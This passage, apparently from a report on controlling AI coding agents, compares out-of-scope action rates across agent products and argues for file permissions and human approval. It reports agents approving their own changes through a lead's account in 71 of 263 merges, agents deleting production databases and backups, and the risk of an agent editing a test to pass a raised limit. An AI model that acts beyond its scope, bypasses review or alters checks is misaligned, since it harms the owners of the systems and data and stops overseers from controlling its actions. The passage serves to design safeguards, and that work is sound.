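File permissions can stop an agent from changing a file regardless of its instructions. A program can also require a person's approval before certain actions. Qu and colleagues found much lower rates of overeager actions in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than in three products that ran with more permissive settings:

| Product | Range across three models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
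|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 1.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 10.4% |
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 27.7% |

The same model went out of scope about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. The products also differ in other ways, so asking for approval may not explain the whole difference. In a sample checked by hand, about a quarter of the actions that the rules flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

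*SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.51% across four products and five models. Its scenarios were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work.

An approval requirement works only if the agent can't approve its own changes. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Manji (2026) of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. In 71 of 263 merges, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

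Agents have also caused serious damage outside experiments. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the production database and backup of a company called PocketOS during a migration in 2026. Two incidents don't show how often such damage occurs. But the Cursor agent ran its command without a confirmation prompt, and requiring approval would have given someone a chance to stop it.

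For the rate limiter, a team could let the agent read the test for the request limit but not edit it. If the agent raised the limit from 60 to 100, the test would fail, and a person would have to decide whether to change the test and the specification. This restriction would also stop the agent from adding new tests to that file, such as a missing one for zero-cost requests, so the team would need to give it a separate file for them.
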